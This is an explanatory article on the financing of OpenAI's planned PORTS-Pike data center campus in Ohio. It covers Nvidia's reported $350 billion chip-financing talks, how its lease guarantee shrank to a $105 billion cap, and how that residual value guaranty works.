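# Nvidia's reported $350 billion chip-financing talks for OpenAI's Ohio campus

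## What is being built in Ohio, and who owns, rents and supplies it?

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus is a data center complex that four companies are planning in Pike County, in southern Ohio. Its buildings will house large numbers of computers to train and run AI models. SB Energy, a developer that the Japanese group SoftBank controls and backs, will build, own and operate the campus. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, will rent it for 20 years. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, will supply the computing equipment.

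The companies announced these roles on August 17, 2026. Three weeks earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Nvidia was in talks to back the lease and was separately discussing financing that could reach $350 billion for OpenAI's chip purchase, according to GovCon Wire's summary, *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease*.

### The site and the companies

The campus takes its name from the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a closed federal uranium-enrichment plant about 50 miles south of Columbus. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission chose the site in 1952 for its power and water. Gaseous diffusion used a great deal of electricity, and the plant's closure left spare capacity on its transmission lines. That capacity is a large part of the site's appeal now. In March 2026, the Department of Energy announced its partnership with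 SoftBank and the local utility, AEP Ohio. The department had already put the site on a list of 16 federal sites where technology companies might build data centers, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*, published that month.

The campus covers both private and federal land. *Portsmouth Data Center*, the developer SB Energy's application for federal permitting help, describes about 2,700 acres of private land next to the old plant. When OpenAI (2026) announced the lease, it described a project that also extends onto land the Department of Energy controls and has cleaned up.

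Very little of the campus has been built yet. A term sheet that Pike County (2026) released for public comment in November allows up to 17 data center buildings, and OpenAI has signed 17 leases, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. Cape Fear Advisors reported that satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared ground near the first two building footprints but no foundations.

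SB Energy started in 2019 as a renewable-energy developer and turned to AI infrastructure in 2025. When it filed for an IPO in September 2026, it had about 2.2 gigawatts of solar and battery projects running and no data center in operation, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). Its revenue for the first half of the year was $138.7 million, and its data center customers had promised it about $430 billion of future business, mostly from leases. The IPO has not happened, and The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that it might slip into 2027.

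SoftBank's backing is limited, because a parent company owes only what it has specifically promised to pay toward its subsidiary's debts. SoftBank may put more of its own money into the campus, but the amount was still undecided in August.

Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment on the campus (Nvidia, 2026). It is also investing in SB Energy and using its credit to support the first part of the construction. Nvidia says it has secured "land, power and shell", meaning the site, its electricity supply and the empty building.

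SB Energy delivers a building with power, cooling and the racks that hold the computers. Its customers bring the servers and chips, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), a summary of the developer's share-sale filing. OpenAI's rent therefore doesn't cover any computing power, and somebody has to pay for the chips separately.

### Why the campus is both 10 gigawatts and 8 gigawatts

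The industry measures data centers by the electricity they use, not by floor area or number of computers. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, by Rooprai and Bautzer of Reuters, estimates that one gigawatt could supply roughly 750,000 American homes.

Accounts of PORTS-Pike give its size as either 10 or 8 gigawatts, and both figures are right. *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), a notice from the developer's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, reports that SB Energy will own a 10-gigawatt data center and that OpenAI will be the customer for 8 "IT-GW". An IT gigawatt is a gigawatt that reaches the computing equipment. The rest of the power goes to cooling and to losses on the way, for instance when transformers step the voltage down. According to Nvidia's announcement, at least 10 gigawatts of new generation "results in" 8 IT gigawatts, so each watt that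 reaches a chip needs about 1.25 watts of generation.

PJM, which runs the transmission grid across Ohio and much of the eastern United States, plans to study roughly 10 gigawatts of data center demand alongside about 10.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*. If the campus will draw about 10 gigawatts from the grid, most of the 2-gigawatt gap must arise on the campus itself, rather than from spare power plants meant to cover breakdowns.

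The campus's IT capacity, about 8 gigawatts, determines how much computing equipment, including chips, the buildings can hold. OpenAI's leases cover all of it (8,024 megawatts). Nvidia has agreed to provide credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts and holds an option on the remaining 3.75 or so, which it can decline.

OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts, about a tenth of the total, in 2028 and the end of construction in 2032. This stage comes first because it can run largely on the existing AEP lines. The later stages need new power plants and transmission.

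### Who controls the power

The planned gas plants, with a capacity of about 9.2 gigawatts, result from a 2025 trade agreement in which Japan agreed to a program of investments in the United States in exchange for lower tariffs. Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant* reported in February 2026 that the plants were among the program's first batch of projects and that the program was worth up to $550 billion. Under the terms the Journal described, the two governments share the proceeds from power sales until Japan has recovered its investment, after which the American share rises to 90 percent.

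Under the plan the Journal described in July, the US government would own the electricity, which gave it a say in who got the campus. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which company would receive the power, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all approached him about the site.

It is less clear who will run the plants than it seemed in the summer. The Journal reported in July that SB Energy would operate them for a government fee. But SB Energy wrote in its share-sale filing that "we do not expect to own or operate the gas-fired generation facilities", and that a different SoftBank affiliate is developing them. The filing is more reliable because it is later and a company is legally liable for what it tells investors in such a document. According to the November 19 version, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, the owner will be a vehicle held jointly by the Commerce Department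 and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a Japanese state bank.

Funding for the gas plants is not settled either. SB Energy told federal permitting officials in its application that the Commerce Department had awarded the plants funding under the trade agreement. But in the November filing, the company said that nobody had yet financed or built them, and that it had signed no agreement with any government body on their funding, construction, ownership or operation.

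The plants are also starting below the headline capacity, with a first project of up to about 2 gigawatts. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reported that the project's developer wants to begin construction in early 2027 and start operations in phases from the third quarter of 2028. The project still needs approval from the Ohio Power Siting Board, which has hearings on the case in December and January.

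AEP Ohio will build the grid connection, at a cost of at least $4.2 billion. The main piece is a 765-kilovolt line roughly 50 miles long. Utilities use that voltage to move bulk power between regions and hardly ever to serve one customer. OpenAI has said SB Energy will pay the full cost of the grid upgrades so that other electricity customers do not.

None of this is unusual for a project this early, but it makes the later gigawatts much less certain than the first 800 megawatts. OpenAI made the development conditional on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. Chips need buildings with power, so any plan to buy them for the whole campus depends on the same conditions.

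### Why OpenAI needs someone else's credit

SB Energy must buy transformers, pour foundations and put up buildings years before it earns any money, because OpenAI starts paying rent only as finished capacity becomes available. The cost is far beyond the developer's own means. According to Quartr's summary, SB Energy plans to spend $173 billion on data centers over about six years. That covers three campuses, but PORTS-Pike accounts for 8.0 of their 8.8 IT gigawatts. At the end of September, the company had just under $1 billion in unrestricted cash.

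It will have to borrow most of the difference and repay the loans from the rent, so a lender's main worry is whether OpenAI can pay that rent for 20 years. Lenders often start with the tenant's credit rating, an outside agency's grade of how likely the tenant is to repay its debts. An investment-grade rating makes it possible to borrow large sums cheaply for long periods, but OpenAI doesn't have one. It is a private company that has yet to turn a profit, and it plans to pay the rent from revenue, which it expects to grow, and from money it raises from investors. Neither is certain for 2035, let alone for the late 2040s.

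This kind of doubt makes borrowing more expensive. Suppose, with invented rates, that SB Energy borrows $10 billion for a few of the buildings. The interest would be $600 million a year at 6 percent and $900 million at 9 percent. Over a campus of this size, the extra cost could decide whether the project gets built. Some lenders would refuse to lend, or lend for a much shorter time, instead of charging a higher rate.

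A company with stronger credit can promise to cover losses if the tenant fails. The lender can then rely on that company's credit as well as OpenAI's, so SB Energy can borrow on better terms than OpenAI's credit alone would allow. Nvidia took on this role. SB Energy evidently regards such support as essential, because its leases allow it to terminate them if the required credit support does not arrive on time.

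### Loans, leases, guarantees and equity

The commitments differ in what is promised and in what the company making the promise could lose, but news reports tend to describe them all as money that Nvidia is "putting into" the campus.

A borrower must repay a **loan** with interest, whether or not the project does well. SB Energy or companies it sets up, not OpenAI, will borrow the money for the buildings. Rooprai and Bautzer reported in August that the debt would probably include project finance loans, which lenders expect to recover from the project's own income, and possibly bonds. The parties had not yet settled the structure.

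A **lease** lets a tenant use something it does not own in return for rent. OpenAI will not borrow the construction money or own the buildings, but its promise to pay 20 years of rent is a heavy fixed obligation. SB Energy's lenders are relying on that promise almost as if OpenAI had borrowed from them.

A **guarantee** is a promise to pay if someone else does not. The guarantor pays nothing when it signs. Nvidia's guarantee at PORTS-Pike is capped at $105 billion. Nvidia will owe nothing under it if OpenAI keeps paying its rent, but if OpenAI defaults, Nvidia could owe up to the full amount when its customer is already in trouble.

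**Equity** is a share of ownership. An equity investor gains if the company prospers but has no right to get the money back, and if the company fails, lenders are repaid first. In January, SoftBank and OpenAI together invested $1 billion in the developer, SB Energy (OpenAI, 2026), so OpenAI owns part of its own landlord. Nvidia said in August that it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, and it has since agreed to buy another $1.5 billion of shares alongside the public offering. Nvidia also holds a stake in OpenAI, having invested $30 billion in it.

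The guarantee has a much larger headline value than the equity, but the equity requires Nvidia to pay more cash whatever happens. Neither funds the chips, which were the subject of the separate $350 billion talks.

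## What was reported about the $350 billion, and was it ever agreed?

The $350 billion figure comes from a single Wall Street Journal article, published on July 26, 2026, which cited unnamed people in reporting that Nvidia was discussing financing for OpenAI's chip purchases. The companies did not announce any such financing when they announced the lease deal three weeks later, and no agreement appears to have become public by early December. The figure looks more like an estimate of what the chips would cost than a sum Nvidia had agreed to provide.

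### The June and July reports

The talks over the campus became public on June 9, when The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating to lease it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports*, the article cited two people with direct knowledge of the talks. Under the plan they described, OpenAI would sign a 20-year lease, start paying once the campus was operating, and control the equipment inside. Nvidia would supply hardware and guarantee both the lease and SB Energy's financing.

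The Information put the cost of the campus at $500 billion or more, including chips, labor, power and other inputs at current prices. Neither Reuters' summary of the article nor The Decoder's account of it, *OpenAI wants its biggest data center yet*, mentions a plan to finance the chips.

That plan surfaced almost seven weeks later, in the Journal. The Straits Times ran Reuters' summary of the article as *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), with the headline figure in Singapore dollars. The Journal's sources described a guarantee of roughly US$250 billion that would cover the lease and the construction debt but not the chips. Reuters wrote that Nvidia was "also discussing financing OpenAI's chip purchases worth up to US$350 billion". The Journal expected the whole project to cost more than $500 billion, including chips.

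Neither Nvidia nor OpenAI confirmed the reports at the time. Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's report, and the two companies and the Commerce Department did not respond to its questions outside business hours. By late the next morning, Nvidia's shares were down 4.5 percent and representatives of both companies still had no immediate comment, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. Axios credited the news of the guarantee to both the Journal and Bloomberg but wrote only that Nvidia was "reportedly considering" a deal on the chips, so the report of chip financing may have depended on the Journal's sources alone.

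People close to a negotiation can know what is being discussed without knowing the final terms. The lease guarantee partly tests these sources' reliability, because Nvidia later provided one. They were right that it was coming and what it was for, but the final cap was $105 billion, well under half the guarantee figure reported in July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026). It is therefore reasonable to believe that Nvidia and OpenAI were discussing chip financing in July, but the gap suggests treating the $350 billion as provisional. Quartz also warned in its account of the Journal's article that the terms were not final and the deal could fall apart.

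### Financing of $350 billion, or purchases of $350 billion?

The outlets that retold the Journal's article disagree about what the $350 billion measures. Some treat it as the size of the financing. Axios described a deal to finance OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion in Nvidia chips. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) reported that Nvidia was considering financing $350 billion worth of graphics cards. Outlook Business' *Nvidia eyes $250 billion financial backing for OpenAI's AI data centre plan* is the most explicit, reporting that the financing deal itself could be worth as much as $350 billion.

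Other reports treat the $350 billion as the size of the purchases, with Nvidia contributing an unstated part. Techstrong IT's *NVIDIA explores $250 billion financing guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data center lease* reported that Nvidia's financing would help OpenAI buy the chips, and that the purchases could eventually total about $350 billion. Quartz also wrote that Nvidia would "help fund" the chips. eWEEK's *Nvidia Weighs $250 Billion OpenAI Backstop for Ohio Data Center* (2026) mentions discussions involving up to $350 billion in computing equipment, but gives no figure for Nvidia's part either.

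Reuters' sentence can be read both ways. The words "worth up to" sit next to "purchases" and most naturally describe them, but a hurried writer could easily attach them to "financing". TechRadar's *Nvidia could invest $250bn in OpenAI's 10Gw Ohio data center* misdescribed the guarantee as an investment. eWEEK warned readers not to add the two amounts and call the result a $600 billion investment.

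The amount Nvidia has at risk could differ by hundreds of billions of dollars depending on how the financing is arranged. If OpenAI bought $350 billion of chips and Nvidia financed all of them, Nvidia would lend OpenAI the full price and have to recover the money from OpenAI's payments or by selling the used chips. In a hypothetical split, banks and bond investors would lend $280 billion, OpenAI would pay $35 billion from its own funds, and Nvidia would lend the remaining $35 billion. Nvidia would then sell the same chips but lend a tenth as much. It could also lend nothing and promise to cover the first $35 billion of the other lenders' losses. A reporter could fairly describe any of these arrangements as Nvidia helping to finance $350 billion of chips.

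An earlier deal between the two companies makes a partial role more plausible. In September 2025, they announced a partnership under which Nvidia could invest in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The blog post *Nvidia May Backstop USA Debt (NVDA)* (climateerinvest, 2025) quotes an October 20, 2025 Journal article about the deal. According to the article, Nvidia had agreed to lease up to 5 million chips to OpenAI, "costing $350 billion by today's standards", and had the right to invest up to $100 billion to help OpenAI pay. Nvidia was also discussing guaranteeing some of the loans OpenAI planned to take out for its own data centers.

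The Journal had already reported the same $350 billion figure nine months before its Ohio report. In that earlier article, $350 billion was the price of the chips, and Nvidia's investment was a separate amount, at most 29 percent of that price.

The headline values of Nvidia's other deals also tend to exceed what it could lose. Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count of more than $750 billion in proposed AI partnerships and financing arrangements involving the company, but only a portion of that would be Nvidia's own capital directly at risk. This evidence doesn't settle what the Journal's sources meant in July, but it makes "Nvidia will lend OpenAI $350 billion" the less likely interpretation.

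### Where the number probably comes from

The summaries of the Journal's article do not show how the $350 billion was derived, but three rough calculations of chip costs come close to it.

One way to arrive at $350 billion is to use the chip price from the 2025 partnership. If $350 billion of chips fills 10 gigawatts, each gigawatt costs $35 billion. In July 2026, reporters were describing PORTS-Pike as a 10-gigawatt campus, so applying that price to the new site would give exactly $350 billion.

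This calculation has a weakness, because only 8 of the 10 gigawatts in Ohio will reach the chips. At $35 billion per gigawatt, those 8 would need about $280 billion of equipment. To reach $350 billion, the chips would have to cost nearly $44 billion per gigawatt, more than they did in 2025.

Another approach is to subtract the cost of the buildings from the cost of the whole campus. If SB Energy's planned $173 billion of data center spending is proportional to capacity, about $157 billion of it is for PORTS-Pike. Subtracting that from The Information's $500 billion leaves $343 billion for everything else, which is mostly computing equipment. Chips would make up about 70 percent of the total cost. The match with the reported $350 billion is only approximate, because The Information's figure was a minimum and SB Energy's costs per gigawatt may differ between sites.

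The third comparison uses Nvidia's own estimate from *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, its post explaining the August deal. Nvidia expected each generation of its systems in the first 4.25 gigawatts to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. If $350 billion covers 8 gigawatts, the share for 4.25 gigawatts is $186 billion, which is within that range. On this estimate, $350 billion would pay for filling the campus once, but not for the later upgrades that Nvidia also expects over the 20-year lease.

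These calculations overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone pricing an AI data center in 2026 would probably start from the cost per gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, and The Information's sources may have done the same. But this means someone could have calculated the $350 billion without knowing anything about a loan, which is the reason to think it is a cost estimate.

The $250 billion guarantee covered OpenAI's lease obligations as well as construction, so subtracting it from the project's total cost does not give the cost of the chips. SiliconANGLE, drawing on CNBC's coverage, described the $250 billion as the amount without the chips, which would bring the total to over $500 billion. That would leave only a little more than $250 billion for the chips, about $100 billion less than the Journal's ceiling.

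The timing also suggests that the figure was an estimate. OpenAI expects its first capacity in 2028, so SiliconANGLE thought the campus would probably use chips that Nvidia had not yet released. Rubin Ultra was due in the second half of 2027, and its successor, Feynman, in 2028. In July 2026, anyone would have struggled to fix the number and price of chips to be delivered as late as 2032. People use a figure like "up to about $350 billion" when they know roughly how much power a site will have and what a gigawatt of equipment costs.

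The two companies may have treated the expected cost of the chips as the most that any financing would need to cover. If so, the Journal's sources could have described that figure in good faith as the size of the deal, though it would not have been an amount that anyone had promised to lend.

### The terms that nobody reported

According to eWEEK, the companies had not disclosed as of late July how long the lease guarantee would last, what would trigger a payment, what Nvidia would receive in return, or the most it could lose. Even less was known about the chip financing, because accounts of the Journal's article give only its purpose and an upper limit.

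The reports do not name a lender. Nvidia could have lent the money itself or used its credit to persuade others to lend. Outside investors finance AI hardware on a large scale. Reuters reported in June that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were financing a $35 billion expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity, using Broadcom chips. The Ohio purchases could be ten times as large, so two firms would be unlikely to finance them alone.

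The interest rate is also missing from the reporting. Each percentage point on $350 billion is $3.5 billion a year, so a loan of that size at Nvidia's borrowing costs would be a very different deal from one at OpenAI's.

OpenAI will rent the buildings for 20 years, but Nvidia expects it to replace the chips several times in that period. If a loan outlasted the chips' useful life, OpenAI would still be paying for old equipment while it tried to buy the next generation. The purchases will also be spread over several years. OpenAI might repay part of the money for the 2028 chips before it borrowed for the 2032 ones, so the debt at any one time could stay well below $350 billion.

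There are also no reported details about **collateral**, the property a lender can seize if the borrower stops paying. The chips are the obvious candidate. But a lender would probably be seizing them when OpenAI was in trouble, and perhaps when demand for AI computing was weak, so they might sell for much less than the unpaid debt. A lender might therefore also want a claim on OpenAI's other income or a promise from Nvidia.

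The most important missing detail is Nvidia's own share of the financing. Without it, the July report could describe a modest loan to OpenAI, a promise to absorb some of the other lenders' losses, or Nvidia financing almost the entire purchase.

OpenAI might not own the chips. *In OpenAI Megadeal, Nvidia Discusses a New Business Model*, by Gardizy and Muppidi, reported that the two companies were discussing a lease instead of a sale while working out their 2025 partnership, citing two people who had spoken to executives at the companies. The July accounts refer to purchases, so a sale is the better guess for Ohio. Under a lease, OpenAI would pay rent for the chips as well as the buildings, and whoever owned the chips would have to find the money to buy them.

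### What the companies announced in August, and the position since

The August 17 announcements confirmed Nvidia as the site's exclusive chip supplier. In late July, eWEEK had noted that no equipment commitment had been announced for the site, and SiliconANGLE had said it was unclear which chips OpenAI would install. How OpenAI would pay for the equipment remained unresolved.

Nvidia's press release and explanatory post describe support for land, power and shell, but neither announces financing for chips. In the post, Nvidia wrote that its support was "limited to defined portions of lease and power payments" and a commitment on residual value. Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* lists the same scope in its key terms.

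The post was a natural place to mention chip financing if Nvidia had agreed to any. One question in its question-and-answer section is whether the arrangement is circular financing, the critics' term for deals in which a supplier's own money returns to it as sales. Nvidia answered: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." This answer covers the rent but not the chips, which are what Nvidia will sell. Elsewhere, Nvidia described its computing equipment as "rentable and financeable", which suggests that it expects lenders to accept its chips as security. It named no lender or amount for Ohio.

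The omission from the August documents does not show whether the chip talks had failed or were only postponed. SB Energy needs construction money years before OpenAI needs chips, so it would have made sense to agree on the guarantee first and the equipment later. Waiting would also let both companies see what the next chips cost and how much of the campus gets power. But Nvidia had already accepted much less exposure on the lease than the July reports suggested, and it may have become equally cautious about the chips.

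No agreement, denial or new round of talks on paying for the Ohio chips appears to have become public between then and early December 2026. That doesn't prove there is no deal, since companies can negotiate for months in private and sometimes sign contracts without a press release. But Nvidia and OpenAI would find it hard to keep a commitment near $350 billion out of their financial disclosures for long. Nvidia has to report large guarantees and loans to its shareholders. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, according to The Decoder, and would have to describe its major debts and contracts in a prospectus to sell shares to the public.

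## What does the lease guarantee cover, and why did it shrink?

Nvidia's lease guarantee protects SB Energy against part of the loss it would suffer if OpenAI stopped paying for the first nine data centers at PORTS-Pike. The guarantee shrank from the reported $250 billion to a cap of $105 billion mainly because it covers about half of the campus instead of all of it.

### From $250 billion to $105 billion

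The July figure was for a guarantee on the whole campus. On August 14, the Journal reported that Nvidia had cut the amount to less than $120 billion. Nvidia would at first back only half of the project and decide about the rest later, according to The Next Web's summary of the article, *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. OpenAI was still negotiating a lease on the full site. The companies signed three days later, with the guarantee capped at $105 billion.

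The Journal's sources for the August 14 report may already have been describing the deal that the companies signed, because $105 billion is also "less than $120 billion". Fortune instead treats the report as a separate, earlier step in the negotiation.

The Journal reported that Nvidia cut the guarantee because investors worried about its exposure. The Next Web concluded that the July fall in Nvidia's share price caused the cut, since nothing about the campus had changed in three weeks. The timing fits, but the Journal is the only source for the explanation. Nvidia did not respond to Reuters' questions about the cut, OpenAI declined to comment, and Nvidia gave no reason when it announced the deal.

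Even without pressure from shareholders, Nvidia had a commercial reason to start by backing only half. The later buildings depend on power plants and transmission lines that nobody has built, so Nvidia had little to gain from backing them in 2026. It kept an option to back them later, after seeing how the construction and OpenAI's finances turn out.

### What Nvidia signed

Nvidia disclosed the deal on August 17 in a Form 8-K, the notice a US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission after a major event. Nine days later, it published the contract, with many of the financial terms blacked out, as an exhibit to its report for the quarter ended July 26 (Nvidia, 2026).

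The contract is a **residual value guaranty**, a promise that an asset will be worth at least a stated minimum, with the guarantor paying any shortfall. Car leases often work this way, as The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* points out. A car guaranty usually covers the vehicle's value when the lease ends, but at PORTS-Pike the buildings' value matters to Nvidia only if OpenAI defaults. Each guaranty expires on the twentieth anniversary of the start of its lease, so if OpenAI pays its rent for those 20 years, Nvidia owes nothing even if the buildings are then worthless.

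Nvidia signed several of these guarantees, which share the $105 billion cap and cover about 4.25 IT gigawatts in nine data centers. Nvidia is apparently backing nine of OpenAI's 17 leases, since the 17 average 472 megawatts each and nine of that size would total almost exactly 4.25 gigawatts. The guarantees average at most about $11.7 billion per data center.

The tenant on each lease is an OpenAI affiliate, and its parent company guarantees all of its obligations. Nvidia is a second guarantor with much stronger credit. SB Energy's side agreed to enter into the lease and the related power contracts "if and only if" Nvidia signed.

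Each guaranty has a **guaranteed minimum value**, the amount against which the parties would measure any loss. It consists of costs for the data center, its power and transmission, and excludes computing equipment. An affiliated power company will contract to buy electricity for the buildings and commit to paying for grid upgrades. If OpenAI moved out, the power company could still owe those bills.

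Power and transmission costs may explain why the cap is higher than the likely cost of the buildings. If SB Energy spends about $157 billion on the whole campus, as its investment plan implies, the first 4.25 IT gigawatts would cost about $83 billion, which is $22 billion below the cap. Nvidia has not published a breakdown, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

### What has to happen before Nvidia pays

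The guarantee can lead to a payment if OpenAI's tenant company defaults by becoming insolvent or by failing to pay what it owes under a lease. A late rent payment alone is not enough. SB Energy must first notify Nvidia, which can pay the overdue amount on OpenAI's behalf to keep the lease in force but has no duty to do so.

The guaranty comes into play only if SB Energy then has the right to terminate the lease and actually intends to. Nvidia gets some time to check that the conditions have been met, and has to pay certain costs while it does so. It can then choose one of five courses:

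- take over the lease, or name another company to take it over
- have SB Energy look for a replacement tenant
- have SB Energy put the property up for sale
- let the lease end
- put off the decision for up to a year, while paying certain costs.

If Nvidia takes over the lease, it doesn't owe the lump sum for the shortfall, but it or a company it names becomes the tenant. This could be the better choice if Nvidia had another customer ready to move in. Nvidia argues that cloud companies, other AI labs and startups could use the capacity if OpenAI left.

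Nvidia blacked out the detailed rules for re-letting and selling, so outsiders can't tell how long SB Energy would have to look for a tenant or how low an offer it would have to accept. These rules greatly affect the size of a payout, because a quick sale in a bad market would leave a larger shortfall than a longer search.

As long as Nvidia keeps up with certain payments, SB Energy must seek money from OpenAI's parent company and any insurance covering lost rent, in addition to Nvidia. Whatever it collects from them reduces Nvidia's maximum liability by the same amount. If the money arrives after Nvidia has paid, SB Energy must pass it on to Nvidia.

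### A payout with invented numbers

Suppose one building has a guaranteed minimum value of $20 billion, a figure well above the real average but chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. If OpenAI stops paying and SB Energy sells the building for $14 billion after costs, Nvidia pays the $6 billion difference, and OpenAI then owes Nvidia that amount.

Nvidia covers the gap between the guaranteed minimum and whatever the owner recoups by re-leasing or selling, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. On that basis, Nvidia would pay nothing if the sale price were $20 billion or more, and $12 billion if it were $8 billion. Nvidia blacked out the exact formula, along with other terms.

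Re-letting is harder to value than a sale because the new tenant's rent arrives over many years. The parties would have to convert that rent into a present-day amount using a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future money. If a new tenant agreed to pay $1.4 billion a year for 15 years, the rent would be worth about $14.5 billion today at a 5 percent discount rate, and Nvidia would owe $5.5 billion. At 8 percent, the rent would be worth about $12 billion, and Nvidia would owe $8 billion. The contract includes a discount rate, presumably for this kind of calculation, but Nvidia withheld the number.

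### What OpenAI's promise to repay is worth

State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise in the 8-K to "reimburse and indemnify NVIDIA for any and all amounts actually paid". On paper, Nvidia would therefore lose nothing.

If OpenAI were insolvent, the promise would be worth only what Nvidia could recover alongside OpenAI's other creditors. If they received 20 cents on the dollar, Nvidia would lose $4.8 billion of the $6 billion in the example. It could do worse than other creditors, because it agreed in the guaranty to put its claims against the tenant behind SB Energy's. It also gave up any claim on the buildings, so it can recover money only from the tenant and the tenant's parent.

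State of AI goes further and argues that the indemnity falls due only when Nvidia can't collect it. That is nearly true for insolvency but too strong for missed payments, because a company can fall behind on rent when it is short of cash for a few months, or stop paying for a building it no longer wants while it still has plenty of money.

In those cases the indemnity could be worth the full amount. Without it, OpenAI might be tempted to abandon an expensive building and leave Nvidia with most of the bill. The indemnity means OpenAI would owe Nvidia that money, so walking away would save OpenAI much less. It therefore protects Nvidia well if OpenAI chooses not to pay, but very little if OpenAI is unable to pay.

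### How the exposure rises and falls

Nvidia does not yet have $105 billion at risk, because each guaranty generally takes effect when its lease begins, which is when the building is ready for use. Nvidia expects the nine data centers to enter service between 2028 and 2030, so its exposure will grow as each one opens.

The guarantee will also shrink as OpenAI pays rent. If a $12 billion guaranty declined evenly over a 20-year lease, $6 billion would remain after ten years. The actual decline may be faster or slower; Nvidia left those figures out of the published contract. But the early guaranties should already be shrinking by the time the last building opens, so the most Nvidia could owe at any one time may be less than $105 billion.

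State of AI calls this schedule the most important omission from the 8-K, since it would help investors estimate Nvidia's likely losses as well as its worst case. Nvidia has since published the contract, which does not include the schedule either.

It is unclear what Nvidia would owe if OpenAI failed before a building was finished. The Next Web reported that the guarantee covers only completed buildings, and the main payment does depend on the building being ready for service. But Nvidia's quarterly report says only that the guaranties "generally" take effect when a lease starts, and the contract defines a separate "Pre-RFS Termination Payment" (RFS means "ready for service"). Nvidia blacked out how the parties would calculate this payment, but it may bear some of the risk during construction. If so, SB Energy's construction lenders would have more protection than the summaries suggest.

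A guaranty from Nvidia can end before its 20 years are up if OpenAI or its parent earns a good enough credit rating, or if OpenAI gives SB Energy a bank guarantee or similar security from a highly rated institution. It also ends if OpenAI terminates the lease under the lease's terms.

State of AI describes the guarantee as a substitute for a credit rating because of the credit-rating condition. That seems right, since getting a rating would not make OpenAI's buildings worth more.

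### Support per gigawatt hardly changed

The headline amount fell by 58 percent between July and August. Dividing each amount by the capacity it covered gives a very different picture.

| Way of counting | July report | August contract |
|---|---|---|
| Gigawatts as reported | $250 billion ÷ 10 = $25 billion each | $105 billion ÷ 4.25 = $24.7 billion each |
| IT gigawatts in both cases | $250 billion ÷ 8 = $31.3 billion each | $105 billion ÷ 4.25 = $24.7 billion each |

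Based on the reported figures, the smaller capacity accounts for about $144 billion of the $145 billion reduction, because support per gigawatt barely changed. The comparison is slightly inexact because July's 10 gigawatts was the campus's total power, while August's 4.25 gigawatts is power for IT equipment only.

If both amounts are measured against IT gigawatts, support per gigawatt fell by about a fifth. The smaller capacity still accounts for about $117 billion of the reduction. Lower support per gigawatt accounts for the remaining $28 billion, which is a rough figure because the July amount was approximate. Whichever way the gigawatts are counted, the guarantee shrank mainly because Nvidia agreed to back less of the campus.

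Nvidia could still use its option to back the other roughly 3.8 IT gigawatts, which at the August rate would add about $93 billion and bring the total to roughly $198 billion. Much of the July guarantee has therefore been postponed and made optional, which benefits Nvidia but could prove temporary.

If Nvidia declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor for that capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's account of SB Energy's share-sale filing. Few companies could guarantee that much, so Nvidia would have a strong position in any later negotiation over the second half of the campus, unless OpenAI had a good credit rating by then.

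Judging by the July reports, the form of Nvidia's commitment changed as well. The reports described a guarantee of OpenAI's lease and the construction debt, under which Nvidia might have had to pay rent for as long as the building stood empty and repay the lender. Under the signed contract, Nvidia chooses how to respond to a default and gets credit for whatever a new tenant or buyer pays.

This deduction could make guaranteeing a gigawatt much less risky for Nvidia in August than in July, even at the same headline price. If 70 percent of a failed building's guaranteed value were recovered, as in the example above, Nvidia would pay only the remaining 30 percent. The Next Web argues that this change matters more than the lower cap. It may be right, but the July terms were never published and could have included a similar deduction. The reduction in covered capacity is much better documented.

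Nvidia faces a large loss only if OpenAI stops paying and the buildings have also lost value. A fall in their value costs Nvidia nothing while OpenAI keeps paying, and if OpenAI stops, Nvidia loses little or nothing as long as another tenant quickly takes the space on similar terms. The Next Web therefore also draws the contrast too sharply when it concludes that Nvidia is backing the buildings and not the rent.

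### Nvidia's investment in SB Energy

Two days before Nvidia announced its $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy, The Information reported that Nvidia was considering investing up to $3 billion, half at signing and half when the developer went public, according to The Next Web. SB Energy's share-sale filing later confirmed the report, showing a $3 billion commitment through two private deals connected to the IPO, according to TechRepublic.

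According to Renaissance Capital, an IPO research firm, the filing describes a private placement (a direct sale of shares to one investor) and a prepaid forward contract (the buyer pays now and receives the shares later). The prepaid forward is probably the $1.5 billion that Nvidia said in August it would invest "now". The other $1.5 billion is for shares at the listing price, SiliconANGLE reported.

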